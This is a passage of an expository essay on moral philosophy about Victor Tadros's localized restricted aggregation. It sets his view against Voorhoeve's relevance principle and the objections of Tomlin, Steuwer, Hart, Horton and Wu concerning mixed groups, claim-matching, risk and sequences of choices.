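# Victor Tadros's Localized Restricted Aggregation and the Problems of Sequences and Risk

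## Many small harms against one large harm, and the view Tadros wanted to improve

Aggregation, in ethics, means combining harms or benefits to different people when deciding what to do. For instance, a health service aggregates when it funds a treatment because modest benefits to thousands of patients together outweigh a large benefit to one. Philosophers have argued for decades about what limits, if any, aggregation has. Victor Tadros, a moral and legal philosopher at the University of Warwick, argues in his 2019 book chapter *Localized Restricted Aggregation* that many small harms can never count against saving someone from a much larger harm, but that they can counterbalance other reasons for saving that person. He meant this to improve on a more familiar view, which developed from two simple rescue cases.

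### One death against paraplegia, one death against headaches

Suppose a rescuer can either save one person from death or save a larger number of people from paraplegia. In a second case, one person again faces death, but the others face only a mild headache. Patrick Tomlin's *On limited aggregation* (2017) opens with this pair of cases, and most of the literature centers on some version of it. Many people would let the one person die to save enough others from lifelong paraplegia, but not to prevent any number of headaches.

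Full aggregation is the view that enough small harms can always outweigh a large harm. It fits the first judgment but clashes with the second, because if each headache has some fixed weight, however slight, then some number of headaches outweighs a life. Refusing to aggregate at all has the opposite problem. A rescuer who always helps whoever stands to lose most will save one person from death rather than prevent any number of headaches, as most people think she should, but she will also save that person when it means leaving a million others to become paraplegic.

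There is some survey evidence on how many people share the two judgments. Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, asked 77 Americans about a hospital that could treat either ten patients with acute appendicitis, who would otherwise die, or a larger number with something less serious. When the lesser condition was a ganglion cyst, a pea-sized bump on the hand that aches about once a month, 94% answered that no number of cysts would justify letting the ten die. When it was a growth causing constant and often severe headaches, 68% still refused to name a number. Across all the comparisons, 58% aggregated in some and not in others, 39% never aggregated, and 3% always did. The survey is small, and it did not ask about paraplegia. Its results count strongly against the claim that full aggregation is common sense, and less strongly against the same claim about never aggregating.

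A defender of full aggregation could try to answer the headache case by adjusting the weights given to harms. Bastian Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, rejects two ways of doing this. The first gives death infinite disvalue, so that no number of headaches is as bad as one death. But then no number of paraplegias is as bad as one death either, and two deaths are no worse than one. The second caps the total badness of each kind of harm, with the cap for headaches set below the badness of one death. Each further victim must then add less badness than the one before, and beyond some very large number *n*, each adds almost none. This implies that a rescuer should prefer saving *n* people from a severe disability and one person from a headache to saving *n* + 1 people from the disability, which is hard to believe.

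Restricted aggregation, also called limited or partial aggregation, doesn't change the weights of harms but limits which harms a rescuer may weigh against each other. Smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one only if the difference in size is not too great. Its defenders usually put this in terms of claims. A claim is a person's moral call on our help, and it is stronger the more that person stands to lose. One claim is relevant to another if it is strong enough by comparison to be weighed against it. Paraplegia is relevant to death, so the numbers matter in the first choice, but headaches are not, so they don't count in the second. T. M. Scanlon described harms as "relevant" to one another in this sense in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), and Frances Kamm had already defended a closely related principle, her Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, in 1993.

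### Voorhoeve's principle and his test of relevance

The most influential version comes from Alex Voorhoeve of the London School of Economics. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls his principle Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. Someone with nothing at stake has none.
2. Claims compete when the rescuer cannot satisfy them together.
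3. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim.
5. The rescuer should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

Suppose a claim against death has a strength of 100, a claim against paraplegia 40, and a claim against a headache 0.001. Three claims against paraplegia total 120 and outweigh one claim against death. A million claims against headaches total 1,000, so they would also outweigh it on full aggregation. Clause 4 excludes the headaches before any adding begins, so the comparison is 100 against zero however many headaches there are. In *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, Kirsten Mann (2022) describes the life claim as disabling the headache claims, not merely outweighing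 them. An outweighed reason still has weight, while a disabled reason has none in that context, though it may have plenty in another. Mann notes that Tadros also draws this distinction.

This leaves open how strong a weaker claim must be to count against a stronger one. Voorhoeve answers by imagining that the person with the weaker claim makes the choice. Most people think morality lets each of us favour ourselves to some extent, so that nobody has to accept paraplegia to save a stranger's life, even if the stranger's death would be the greater loss. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a mild headache. On Voorhoeve's test, a claim counts against a stranger's stronger claim if its holder could permissibly put it first, so a claim to avoid paraplegia counts against a claim to be saved from death, but a claim to avoid a mild headache does not.

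The test lets the rescuer justify her choice to the people she leaves without help. Steuwer, who adopts the test, explains how this works in the headache case. Each person with a headache would have had to put the stranger's life first, even with all the partiality towards herself that morality allows, so she can hardly complain when a rescuer with no such partiality does the same. The person facing death loses out only to people who were entitled to press their claims against hers. In a later article, *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017), Voorhoeve puts the condition in terms of sympathy. A claim counts if and only if one could sympathize with its holder's desire to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. He grounds this partly in respect for the person with the most at stake.

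### Objections to the test

Tadros attacks Voorhoeve's test on pages 176–78 of his chapter with a counterexample about losing a finger, which Kneer and Viehoff report and also find in Kamm. It seems that a person may keep her own finger even when giving it up would save a stranger's life. The test therefore implies that lost fingers are relevant to death, and that a rescuer who could save enough fingers ought to let somebody die. Yet it also seems that no number of fingers should count against a life. Anyone who accepts both judgments has to give up the test, because some harms that a person may refuse to bear to save a life are not harms that a third party may add up against a life.

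Tadros does not replace the test with another. He thinks that some facts, such as that a person will lose a finger, ordinarily ground duties, and that the context determines whether they do so in a particular case. How it determines this is, in his words, "morally basic". The position is consistent, but it means Tadros has to rely on judgments about the rescue cases themselves, whereas Voorhoeve could hope to work out the threshold from something people already have views about.

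A defender of the test can reject either half of the counterexample. She can say that we must give up a finger to save a life, or that enough lost fingers do outweigh a life. Another of Kneer and Viehoff's experiments, with 138 participants, suggests that neither view is unusual. They first asked whether a hospital near a sawmill should ever put surgery for severed fingers ahead of saving one patient with a head injury, and 66% said it should not, however many fingers it could save. They then asked participants for the worst injury they would be morally required to accept to rescue a stranger from a burning building. Of those who had refused to aggregate fingers, about 41% set the limit below the loss of a finger, and so hold both of the judgments that Tadros needs. But 24% of the same group thought they had to accept anything short of death. Kneer and Viehoff point out that such figures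 cannot refute Voorhoeve, because his claim is about the correct view of what we may keep for ourselves, not the average view.

Philosophers are divided too. Steuwer writes that some who work on aggregation have found Tadros's critique convincing, but that he remains "unconvinced", and he leaves his reasons for another occasion. He also says the objection was an important reason for Alec Walen to develop an alternative that Walen calls "weak aggregation". Walen's *Risks and weak aggregation* (2020) is mainly about how to model risk, but according to Mann, Walen also suggests there that relevance need not be all or nothing. A claim might gradually lose moral weight as the gap between it and the strongest competing claim widens, until its weight reaches zero. A headache would then count for more against a lost fingertip than against a lost finger.

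Campbell Brown (2022), in *Aggregation and self-sacrifice*, raises a separate objection. Voorhoeve's test ties how we should treat other people to how far we may favour ourselves, and Brown argues that this implies a spurious correlation between favouring aggregation and egoism. The more morality lets us favour ourselves, the weaker the claims that pass the test, and the smaller the harms a rescuer must add up against a life. Someone who thought he could let a stranger die to avoid a headache would have to count headaches, while someone who thought he could never prefer himself to a person with more to lose would have to reject all aggregation across harms of different sizes. The test would therefore make utilitarianism incoherent, because it combines strict impartiality with full aggregation, but utilitarianism does not seem to be incoherent in this way, whatever its other faults.

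The fingers experiment did find a faint version of the correlation. Among participants willing to aggregate fingers, 60% set the limit of required sacrifice below a finger, compared with 41% of those unwilling to aggregate them. But over the whole range of injuries, the correlation was very small (0.16) and fell just short of statistical significance. People who think about both questions do not seem to derive one answer from the other.

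### Tomlin's problem with mixed groups

Someone who accepts all these objections could drop the test and keep the five clauses, with a different account of what makes a claim strong enough. Tomlin's problem is more serious because it concerns the clauses themselves. In the standard cases, everyone within a group faces the same harm. Members of real groups almost always face harms of different sizes, if only because the same disease is worse for some patients than for others. Voorhoeve had confined his 2014 discussion to groups whose members all face the same harm. Tomlin replies that a principle that works only for such groups would be useless outside philosophers' examples.

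Clause 4 is ambiguous when a group is mixed, and Tomlin distinguishes two readings of "strongest competing claim". Under Anchor by Competition, it is the strongest claim on the other side. Under Anchor by Strength, it is the strongest claim anywhere in the decision, including claims in the same group. He tests both readings with three harms. Severe impairment is relevant to death, and ten cases of it outweigh one death. Mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment, and ten cases of it outweigh one severe case, but mild impairment is not relevant to death. Strengths of 100 for death, 10.1 for severe impairment and 1.1 for mild impairment fit these stipulations.

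Under Anchor by Competition, Group B, ten people facing severe impairment, beats Group A, one dying person, by 101 to 100. But if one person facing mild impairment joins A and a billion such people join B, the rescuer must switch to A. The new claim in A is relevant because it competes with severe impairments, and it raises A's total to 101.1. B's total stays at 101 because its billion new claims compete with a death and so are not relevant. This violates what Tomlin calls Equal Consideration for Equal Claims, the principle that equally strong claims should have equal weight in deciding which group to save.

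Anchor by Strength avoids that, since it tests every claim against the same standard, but it fails elsewhere. Let A be a hundred people facing mild impairment and B ten facing severe impairment. A wins by 110 to 101, and Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew setting off for A on their ethics adviser's advice. When they learn that A also contains someone who is dying, they row harder, but the adviser tells them to turn around. With a death in the decision, mild impairments no longer count, and the dying person's 100 loses to B's 101. This violates the Principle of Addition, which holds that merely adding a claim to a group cannot make that group less worth choosing against a fixed alternative.

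| Reading of clause 4 | Group A | Group B | Relevant strength, A to B | Save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, before | 1 death | 10 severe | 100 to 101 | B |
| Competition, after | 1 death, 1 mild | 10 severe, 1 billion mild | 101.1 to 101 | A |
| Strength, before | 100 mild | 10 severe | 110 to 101 | A |
| Strength, after | 100 mild, 1 death | 10 severe | 100 to 101 | B |

Voorhoeve and Kamm have answered other puzzles about restricted aggregation by arguing that it would be disrespectful to let someone die to spare others trivial harms. Tomlin argues that appealing to respect doesn't help with these two cases. In the first, the rescuer was already prepared to let the dying person die to save ten people with relevant claims, and it is hard to see how saving those same ten along with a billion others could insult the dying person. In the second, the rescuer turns away from a dying person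 because she is dying, which is bad for her and hard to see as a form of respect.

He also tries two repairs. The first lets irrelevance spread, so that a kind of claim that is irrelevant anywhere in the decision is irrelevant everywhere. This gives the right answer in the lifeboat case, but Tomlin finds another case in which adding a dying person to a group means the rescuer should no longer save that group. The second lets relevance spread, so that a claim counts if it is at least as strong as some other claim that counts. If a rescuer can either save one person's life or spare a vast crowd mild impairment, the rescuer should save the life. But if someone facing mild impairment is added to the dying person's side, that person's claim is relevant to the equal claims opposite. All the mild claims then count, and together they outweigh the death, although they were supposed never to count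 against a life.

Tomlin suspects that no anchoring rule will satisfy both principles. If a claim's relevance depends only on the claims in the other group, there will be several anchors, and equal claims will be treated unequally. If everybody has the same anchor, a strong claim can make weaker claims in its own group irrelevant. Mann (2020) replies in *The Relevance View* that the view's internal logic is sound, and she defends the competition reading. Anyone who adopts that reading unmodified still has to accept the verdict about the billion.

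Steuwer observes that both readings are global, meaning that each claim is either relevant or irrelevant in the choice situation as a whole. Towards the end of his article, Tomlin tentatively suggests judging relevance locally instead, by weighing one claim against another, and credits the idea to Garrett Cullity and Tadros.

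## What Tadros proposes, and how it handles groups with mixed harms

Tadros develops this local suggestion into a full view. In *Localized Restricted Aggregation*, small harms never count against preventing a much larger harm itself, but they can counterbalance the rescuer's other reasons for saving the person who faces it. They can therefore help to justify leaving that person to suffer the larger harm. On the more familiar view, small harms contribute nothing to such a decision.

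### Weighing claims pair by pair

Van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, credits Tadros with introducing the distinction between global and local restrictions. Under a local restriction, the rescuer may not weigh a small claim against a much stronger one, but may weigh it against other claims or reasons in the same decision. The restriction is "localized" because it covers one comparison at a time, not because it covers one choice situation at a time, which is true of global restrictions too. If a death, a sprained wrist and a headache are all at stake, the headache counts for nothing against the death but may count against the wrist.

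The most obvious "other reasons" are the harms facing other people whom the rescuer would save along with the person who has the most to lose. Tadros's own term, "duty-grounding types of facts" (quoted in Hart 2022, *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*), is wider, and seems to cover a promise to save someone as well as harm to others in the group. The debate since then has dealt almost entirely with other people's claims.

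Hart gives a case that shows why one might prefer the local restriction. A doctor can send her resources to Ward A, where one man is dying, or to Ward B, where a hundred people will each lose a hand. Suppose that no number of lost hands counts against a life, so she chooses Ward A. Then a dying woman arrives in Ward B. On a global restriction, the hands count for nothing because a death is at stake, and the doctor should toss a coin. On the local restriction, the two deaths balance, and the doctor should choose Ward B because she can also save the hands there. Hart thinks, plausibly, that ignoring the hundred people once everything else is equal would be disrespectful to them.

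The local restriction also handles the two cases that Tomlin used against Voorhoeve's principle. In the lifeboat case, balancing the death uses up 100 of the 101 harms on the other side. The hundred mild impairments easily outweigh the one that is left, so the crew row on. In the case with a billion mild impairments, the one mild impairment on the dying person's side balances only one of the billion, and the rescuer has no reason to switch. Van Gils gets the same results from a more precise version of the local restriction, which he developed with Tomlin.

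### Steuwer's Case One

In those cases the local restriction gives the verdicts most people want. Steuwer's Case One is harder. Group A contains one severe and one moderate impairment, and Group B contains ten moderate and eleven mild ones. Ten claims at one level are together as strong as one claim at the next level up, so severe, moderate and mild claims can have strengths of 100, 10 and 1. Mild impairments are relevant to moderate ones, and moderate ones to severe ones, but mild ones are not relevant to severe ones.

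On a global restriction the mild impairments drop out, and A wins by 110 to 100. On a local restriction, a rescuer who starts with the strongest claim reasons as follows:

1. The ten moderate impairments in B balance the severe impairment in A.
2. This leaves the moderate impairment in A against the eleven mild ones in B.
3. Ten of the mild impairments balance the moderate one, and the eleventh decides for B.

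Without the mild impairments, there would have been nothing to weigh against A's moderate impairment at the second step, and the rescuer would have saved A. The mild impairments reverse that decision, even though the rescuer never weighs them against the severe impairment.

Steuwer thinks this verdict disrespects the person with the severe impairment. He holds that everyone we fail to save is entitled to a respectful justification, and that we cannot give her one if we leave her for the sake of people whose claims are irrelevant to hers. He therefore keeps the local restriction but adds a global veto, which lets someone with a strong claim block any type of claim that is irrelevant to hers if counting it would leave her without help. In Case One she blocks the mild impairments, and the rescuer saves A. She has no reason to block claims on her own side. If A contained one severe and eleven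 mild impairments and B contained eleven moderate ones, the mild impairments would count and A would win by 111 to 110.

A defender of the local restriction can reply that nobody has told the severely impaired person that mild impairments outweigh hers. Ten people with relevant claims balanced her claim, so it entitled her to no more than an equal chance. Her advantage came from her companion's moderate impairment, and people with mild impairments may press their claims against that. Steuwer anticipates a related worry, that her claim is counted twice if it first balances the ten and then vetoes the eleven. He answers that a balanced claim loses its power to settle the decision, but its holder keeps her right to respectful treatment. He and the defender disagree about what it means to leave someone without help *for the sake of* other people. Steuwer thinks it is enough that the other people's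 claims made the difference, while the defender thinks it also matters which claim they were set against.

The veto has its own drawback, which is that adding the same harm to both groups can change which group wins. In the variant where A contains one severe and eleven mild impairments and B contains eleven moderate ones, A wins. If one severe impairment is added to each group, the person added to B can veto the mild impairments in A, so B wins by 210 to 200. Steuwer accepts this result because the rescuer must now also justify herself to a severely impaired person in B. On a purely local restriction, the two added impairments balance and A still wins.

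### Two equal deaths and a sore throat

If small harms may break a tie between larger ones, then very small harms may too. In a case of Kamm's, a rescuer can either save A's life or save B's life and also cure C's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should make no difference. In another passage that Hart quotes, Tadros admits that on the local restriction the rescuer ought to save B and cure C rather than toss a coin, "which seems wrong".

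He offers defenders of the view an amendment. If the rescuer chooses B because of the sore throat, then the sore throat is what permits her to deny A the equal chance of life that she would otherwise owe him. A defender can say that a sore throat cannot ground such a permission, either alone or together with other facts. It can outweigh only those duty-grounding facts that do not disable it. Applied to Case One, the amendment seems to produce a coin toss. Ten mild impairments can still balance the companion's moderate one, but the eleventh cannot justify denying the severely impaired person an equal chance. She loses an otherwise certain rescue but keeps a 50% chance of it, which partly answers Steuwer's objection.

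Hart argues that the amendment forces Tadros to give up the judgment that a hundred lost hands should decide between two deaths but should not outweigh one death. Hart reasons that if lost hands can make it permissible to deny a dying man his chance of rescue, they can also outweigh his death, and if they can't, they cannot break the tie. This follows only if the same threshold applies to both questions. As Hart notes, Tadros could avoid this conclusion by accepting that a claim may be strong enough to count against someone's *chance* of rescue without being strong enough to count against the rescue itself. Hart builds his own view on that distinction.

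Others think the sore throat should break the tie. Rüger (2020) once shared Kamm's judgment but gave it up on reflection. In *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, he argues that if the reasons for two options really are equal, any further reason for one of them should settle the matter. A defender of the local restriction who agrees with him doesn't need the amendment.

### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) contains a more general challenge, a dilemma for every form of restricted aggregation. His own version sets one death against 4,000 lost fingers and then adds twenty lost arms to each side. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, sharpens it with different numbers:

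| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 death | 1,000 lost fingers |
| Added later | 100 cases of paraplegia | 5 lost limbs |

Hart ranks four harms from worst to least bad: death, paraplegia, a lost limb and a lost finger. Two claims at one level are together as strong as one claim at the next level up, and a claim is relevant to claims up to two levels above it. Strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 fit these stipulations. Lost limbs are therefore relevant to death, and lost fingers are relevant to paraplegia but not to death.

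At first the rescuer should clearly save A. After the additions, the answer depends on which claims she matches with which. If she begins with the death, four lost limbs balance it and one limb is left over. That limb and a thousand fingers, with a combined strength of 1,002, outweigh the hundred cases of paraplegia, with a combined strength of 400, so she switches to B. If she instead begins by matching the five lost limbs with the paraplegias, two and a half cases of paraplegia balance all five limbs. B then has no claims left that are relevant to the death, so she stays with A.

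On the first horn of the dilemma, the rescuer switches from A to B, even though A has gained a hundred people facing paraplegia and B has gained only five people facing a lesser harm.

Staying with A leads to the second horn of the dilemma. If the final decision is split into two, the rescuer should save the five limbs rather than prevent the one death, by 10 to 8, and save the thousand fingers rather than prevent the hundred cases of paraplegia, by 1,000 to 400. But if she stays with A when the groups merge, she prevents the death and the paraplegia, even though she should choose the other group in each separate decision. This violates what Hart calls Weak Additivity, the principle that if one option is preferable to a second, and a third to a fourth, then the first and third together are preferable to the second and fourth together.

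Tadros's chapter does not seem to settle which way the rescuer should match claims. Van Gils reports that Tadros refined his view somewhat in response to Horton, but Van Gils finds it clear only that claims must be matched, which he thinks could be done in many ways. To get a verdict on Horton's case, a reader therefore has to add a matching rule to the view.

### Three matching rules

Van Gils and Tomlin's rule, Sequential Claims-Matching, starts with the strongest kind of claim. The rescuer first matches equal claims of this kind across the two groups. She then sets any left over against weaker but relevant claims on the other side, puts the matched claims aside, and repeats the procedure with the strongest kind still unmatched. If at any stage the relevant claims cannot outweigh the strongest ones, she saves the group with the strongest ones.

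Under this rule she matches the death with lost limbs and switches to B, so the rule faces the first horn of the dilemma. The rule also doesn't always settle which claims she should balance against each other. Suppose B has one remaining claim at level 2 and twenty at level 6, while A has two at level 3 and four at level 4. The rescuer could balance the level 2 claim with either the two at level 3 or the four at level 4. If she uses the two, B wins because its twenty claims outweigh the four left in A. If she uses the four, A wins because the twenty claims are not relevant to the two left in A.

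Van Gils also considers a rule called Strongest Decides, on which the rescuer matches claims in whatever way favours the person with the strongest claim. In Hart's case, the dying person would have the limbs matched with the paraplegias, and A would win. Hart (2023), in *Non-Additive Approaches to Aggregation*, objects that this lets the dying person gerrymander the result. For example, five lost limbs outweigh one death. But if ten people facing the loss of a hand join each side, the dying person can have the hands on her side matched with the limbs. The hands on the other side are not relevant to her death, so she now wins, although both sides gained the same claims.

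Hart's own rule, Match by Closeness, is that the rescuer should, where possible, match each claim with the relevant claims closest to it in strength. Lost limbs, for example, should be matched with paraplegias before they are matched with a death. Part of his defense is that, when the rescuer leaves someone to face paraplegia, it is better to tell that person she lost out to others facing paraplegia or a similar harm than to people with injured fingers.

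The rule also matters in Steuwer's Case One. A rescuer who matches by closeness first matches A's moderate impairment with one of the ten in B. The severe impairment then faces nine moderate ones, which are too few to outweigh it, and eleven mild ones, which may not count against it. She saves A without any veto. This assumes that once the nine moderate impairments have balanced most of the severe claim, she may not set the mild ones against the remaining tenth. Van Gils leans towards allowing such comparisons, but they seem to be exactly what Tadros wants to forbid. So the verdict that Steuwer finds disrespectful depends on both the local restriction and a particular order of matching, and Tadros need not accept that order.

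The local restriction and Steuwer's veto also conflict in a simpler case. Groups A and B each contain one severe impairment, and A also contains one moderate impairment while B contains eleven mild ones. The severe impairments balance on all three matching rules, leaving one moderate impairment against eleven mild ones. The local restriction then favours B, or a coin toss if Tadros adopts his amendment, whereas Steuwer's veto favours A.

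### How bad are the two horns?

Hart considers the first horn devastating because the claims added to A are both stronger and more numerous than those added to B, so a rescuer who switches ignores an improvement in A that nothing offsets. He concludes that this horn can be avoided, and Match by Closeness avoids it. He thinks the second horn is unavoidable but tolerable.

To show that nobody who restricts aggregation can avoid the second horn, Hart divides the same people differently:

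| Choice | Save |
|---|---|
| 1 death or 5 lost limbs | the limbs |
| 100 cases of paraplegia or 1,000 lost fingers | the fingers |
| 1 death or 1,000 lost fingers | the life |
| 100 cases of paraplegia or 5 lost limbs | the paraplegias |

Given Weak Additivity, the first two verdicts imply that the rescuer should save B when the groups merge, and the last two imply that she should save A. She cannot do both, so anyone who accepts all four verdicts has to reject Weak Additivity, whatever they decide about the merged groups. Steuwer makes the same point with his own numbers. This point counts against restricted aggregation in general and gives no reason to prefer a global restriction to Tadros's.

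Hart thinks the principle can be given up anyway. A bookend is worth more with its pair, and a football team can win a match even if each player is worse than his opposite number, because its players work well together. Claims also interact on any restricted view, since the presence of a death changes which claims lost fingers may count against. Merging the groups also lets the rescuer make closer comparisons than she could before. Neither addition dominates the other here, since each of the hundred people facing paraplegia has more at stake than any of the thousand with injured fingers, but the second group is larger.

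Horton argues that the second horn is absurd. He imagines two pairs of buttons, one pair for each of the first two choices in the table. On this horn, a rescuer whose arms are too short to reach both pairs at once should press the button for the limbs and then the button for the fingers, but with slightly longer arms she could permissibly have saved the dying person and the hundred facing paraplegia instead. Hart replies that the cases differ because, with the buttons, saving the limbs leaves her free to save either of the other groups, whereas in the merged case it commits her to saving the fingers. He would treat independent choices separately, however long the rescuer's arms are.

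That answers the example, but Weak Additivity remains just as attractive. Full aggregation satisfies the principle but implies that enough lost fingers can outweigh a life, and Horton takes his dilemma as a reason to accept that implication. Van Gils is less sure than Hart which horn is worse. He thinks the second "looks terrible" and would rather accept the first, although he also accuses Horton of wrongly assuming that what is true of the separate choices must be true of the combined one.

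### Rüger's alternative

Rüger's view, Aggregation with Constraints, does not use matching. It holds that the rescuer should help a person who has much more at stake than anyone whose interests conflict with hers. If there is no such person, the rescuer should bring about the best outcome, and every harm may count towards that. Rüger notes that he and Tadros both think adding relevant claims can change what a rescuer ought to do in a way that adding irrelevant ones should not. He calls Tadros's view otherwise very different from his own.

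In Hart's case, the five lost limbs are close enough in severity to death to lift the constraint, so all thousand fingers count and B wins by 1,010 to 408. Rüger finds such results odd at first sight but accepts them because the dying person no longer has far more at stake than everyone on the other side.

Rüger's view fares worse when a rescuer can save either two people from death, or one person from death and a crowd from sore throats. Since someone faces death on each side, nobody has much more at stake than everyone on the other side, and Rüger accepts that with enough sore throats the rescuer should let the two die. Under Tadros's restriction, one death balances another, and no number of sore throats can count against the remaining death.

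## Whether permissible single choices can add up to a wrong sequence

Horton's 2018 dilemma is about merging two rescues into one. A related challenge is about the combined result of choices that remain separate. Hospitals and governments repeatedly choose whom to help, and a rule that seems right each time may still produce a bad overall result.

### Parfit's years and minutes

Derek Parfit made this objection in *Justifiability to Each Person* (2003) against the claim that it is right to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each. Suppose a community of a million people faces a million such choices, one for each person who could receive the year. Everybody gains one year if the community always chooses the year, but almost a million minutes, or about 1.9 years, if it always chooses the minutes. Parfit concludes that the claim is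 false, even though it seems plausible.

Arithmetic alone doesn't show that a bad series must contain a bad step, since one dose of a painkiller can be harmless even if fifty doses in an hour would kill. But doses interact in the body, whereas an extra minute of life is the same benefit whatever the community decides next.

Someone who restricts aggregation can give a better answer by pointing out that the same people gain and lose throughout. Over the whole series, each person does almost eleven months better with the minutes, so the community can choose them without adding up different people's claims. In a one-off choice, the person who missed out on the year would get almost nothing in return, so the year can still take priority. A drawback of this answer is that the right choice depends on whether it belongs to a series.

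### Horton's corridor

This answer doesn't work against the argument in Horton's *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020), because there the people who gain are not the people who lose. Horton thinks the only plausible response is to accept full aggregation. Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* (2021) reconstructs the argument with three slightly altered cases, which use "zillion" for some enormous number.

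In the first case, a rescuer can cure someone's headache by snapping her fingers, but doing so has a one in a zillion chance of killing somebody else. It seems she ought to snap her fingers. People who drive to a shop to fetch aspirin for a friend also put strangers at some tiny risk, and nobody objects.

In the second case, a zillion people on the rescuer's left have headaches, and a zillion others are on her right. If she snaps, she cures all the headaches but kills one random person on the right. It seems she must not snap, since no number of headaches counts against a life.

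In the third case, she has to walk down a corridor with a zillion rooms on each side. Each room on the left holds someone with a headache, and each room on the right holds someone else. Pressing the button between each pair of rooms cures the person on the left and gives the person on the right a ticket in a lottery with a zillion tickets. After she has passed every room, a random draw picks one ticket, and whoever holds it dies. Each press therefore has the same effects as the first snap. If she presses every button, someone is certain to hold the drawn ticket, so the presses together have the same effects as the second snap.

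Horton calls a single press "exactly like" the first snap. Wu spells out the premises that lead from there to a contradiction:

1. The rescuer must snap to cure the single headache.
2. If so, she must press each button in the corridor, because each press has the same effects as that snap and no other press changes them. Wu calls this premise Moral Equivalence.
3. If she must press each button, she may carry out the whole series of presses. This is Individual Choices to Sequences.
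4. If she may carry out the whole series, then in a separate, single choice she may pick its outcome over the outcome of pressing nothing. This is Sequences to Outcomes.
5. That single choice is the second case, so she may snap there after all.

This version begins with requirements and ends with a permission. Wu also gives a version with only permissions and another with only requirements.

### Three days and six islands

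Wu shows that the same premises cause trouble even when nothing is uncertain, so a defender of restricted aggregation who blames the risk in the first case would need more than a different way to measure a tiny chance of death. His example assumes that 20 arms outweigh one life, that 20 fingers outweigh one arm, and that no number of fingers outweighs a life. A rescuer knows in advance that she will face three choices on three days, each between two islands. Nobody lives on more than one island.

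| Day | She saves | She could have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms (island D) | 2 lives (island A) |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers (island E) | 80 arms (island B) |
| Wednesday | 1 life (island F) | 3,200 fingers (island C) |
| In total | 1 life, 40 arms, 1,600 fingers | 2 lives, 80 arms, 3,200 fingers |

On Wu's assumptions, she chooses correctly every day, but she could have saved twice as many lives, arms and fingers. If she had to make a single choice between saving islands A, B and C and saving islands D, E and F, she would clearly have to save A, B and C. Yet the daily verdicts and the linking premises together imply that she may save D, E and F instead. Anyone who restricts aggregation therefore has to reject at least one premise in each version of the argument, whatever they think about risk.

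The problem arises from a cycle. Saving 20 arms outweighs saving one life, saving 400 fingers outweighs saving those arms, and saving one life outweighs saving the fingers. A rescuer who never aggregated would avoid the cycle by saving A, B and F, a total of 3 lives and 80 arms. One who always aggregated at these rates would save D, E and C.

Tadros's view gives the same daily verdicts about the islands. Everyone on an island faces the same harm, so on Wednesday the rescuer's only reason to save the person on F is to prevent that person's death. The local restriction keeps the small harms on C from counting against that reason, and there are no other reasons for them to counterbalance. On Monday and Tuesday the harms are close enough in severity for the numbers to count. If she decides everything at once, each claim on D, E and F balances an equal claim on A, B and C. That leaves one life,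 40 arms and 1,600 fingers unbalanced on A, B and C, so she saves those islands.

This last verdict depends on how she matches the claims. If she matched the two lives with the 40 arms, the 80 arms with the 1,600 fingers, and the 3,200 fingers with the one life, the smaller group would win even in a single decision. Hart's Match by Closeness excludes this, since it matches equal claims first. Van Gils and Tomlin's rule lets some of the arms on D balance the spare life on A, but it still favours the larger group, which has more fingers than the other side can match. Tadros needs a rule like these. In the three-day case, though, the rescuer has to match the claims in a way that a good rule would exclude, because the days determine which claims compete.

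### Wu's case against the linking premises

Wu thinks the linking premises fail for reasons unrelated to restricted aggregation. He appeals to parity to argue against the version that uses permissions throughout. Two options are on a par if someone prefers neither, and a small improvement to one wouldn't change that. Suppose coffee and tea are on a par for someone. On Monday she can have coffee and a dollar, or tea. On Tuesday she can have tea and a dollar, or coffee. She may choose either option each day, but if she takes the tea and then the coffee, she ends up with both drinks and no money when she could have had both drinks and two dollars.

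Acts beyond the call of duty raise a similar problem. Wu thinks we need not give up a zillionth of a dollar so that one stranger gains a dollar, but must give up a dollar so that a zillion strangers gain a dollar each.

Against the version that uses requirements throughout, he appeals to personal prerogatives, the permissions to favour ourselves on which Voorhoeve's test also relies. It seems that someone already in great pain must bear one more second of it to spare a hundred people an hour of great pain. But nobody has to bear decades of pain to spare others an hour each, however many others there are. With enough extra seconds, the first judgment leads to the decades that the second says we may refuse. (Wu's figure of 20,000 seconds comes to five and a half hours, not the five and a half decades he gives, but about 1.7 billion seconds would do.)

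A full aggregationist can easily avoid the problem in this example. She can say that we may give our own pain extra weight, but only by a fixed multiple. If sparing others a hundred hours of pain is enough to require us to bear one second of it, then sparing them 1.7 billion times as much is enough to require us to bear the decades. She would reject the second judgment anyway, since it treats the number of people helped as irrelevant.

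For the mixed version, Wu turns to cyclical preferences and a case from Warren Quinn (1990). A machine gives someone electric shocks on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each step up is barely noticeable and earns the person $10,000, so each step seems worth taking. But if the top setting is painful enough, anyone choosing between that setting with $10 million and no shocks with no money should choose no shocks.

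Wu concedes that cyclical preferences are "far more controversial" than restricted aggregation, so an opponent could accept the mixed version and reject the others. Wu objects that this looks ad hoc, because it is hard to see a principled difference between them. But the mixed version does differ in principle, because its step from single choices to sequences is weaker than the corresponding step in either of the other versions and follows from both. It rules out only a morality that demands every act in a series and forbids the series. Someone could accept that step while agreeing, because of the coffee and tea case, that permissible acts sometimes add up to an impermissible series. Horton's argument needs only the mixed version, and Wu's counterexample to that version is his most disputed one.

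### Deciding day by day or planning ahead

Wu also offers a diagnosis independent of the examples, which distinguishes two ways of choosing over time. An agent who takes the Immediate Perspective considers only the effects of her current choice, including its effects on her later options. An agent who takes the Planning Perspective considers every outcome she could reach and chooses a series of actions that leads to one of the best.

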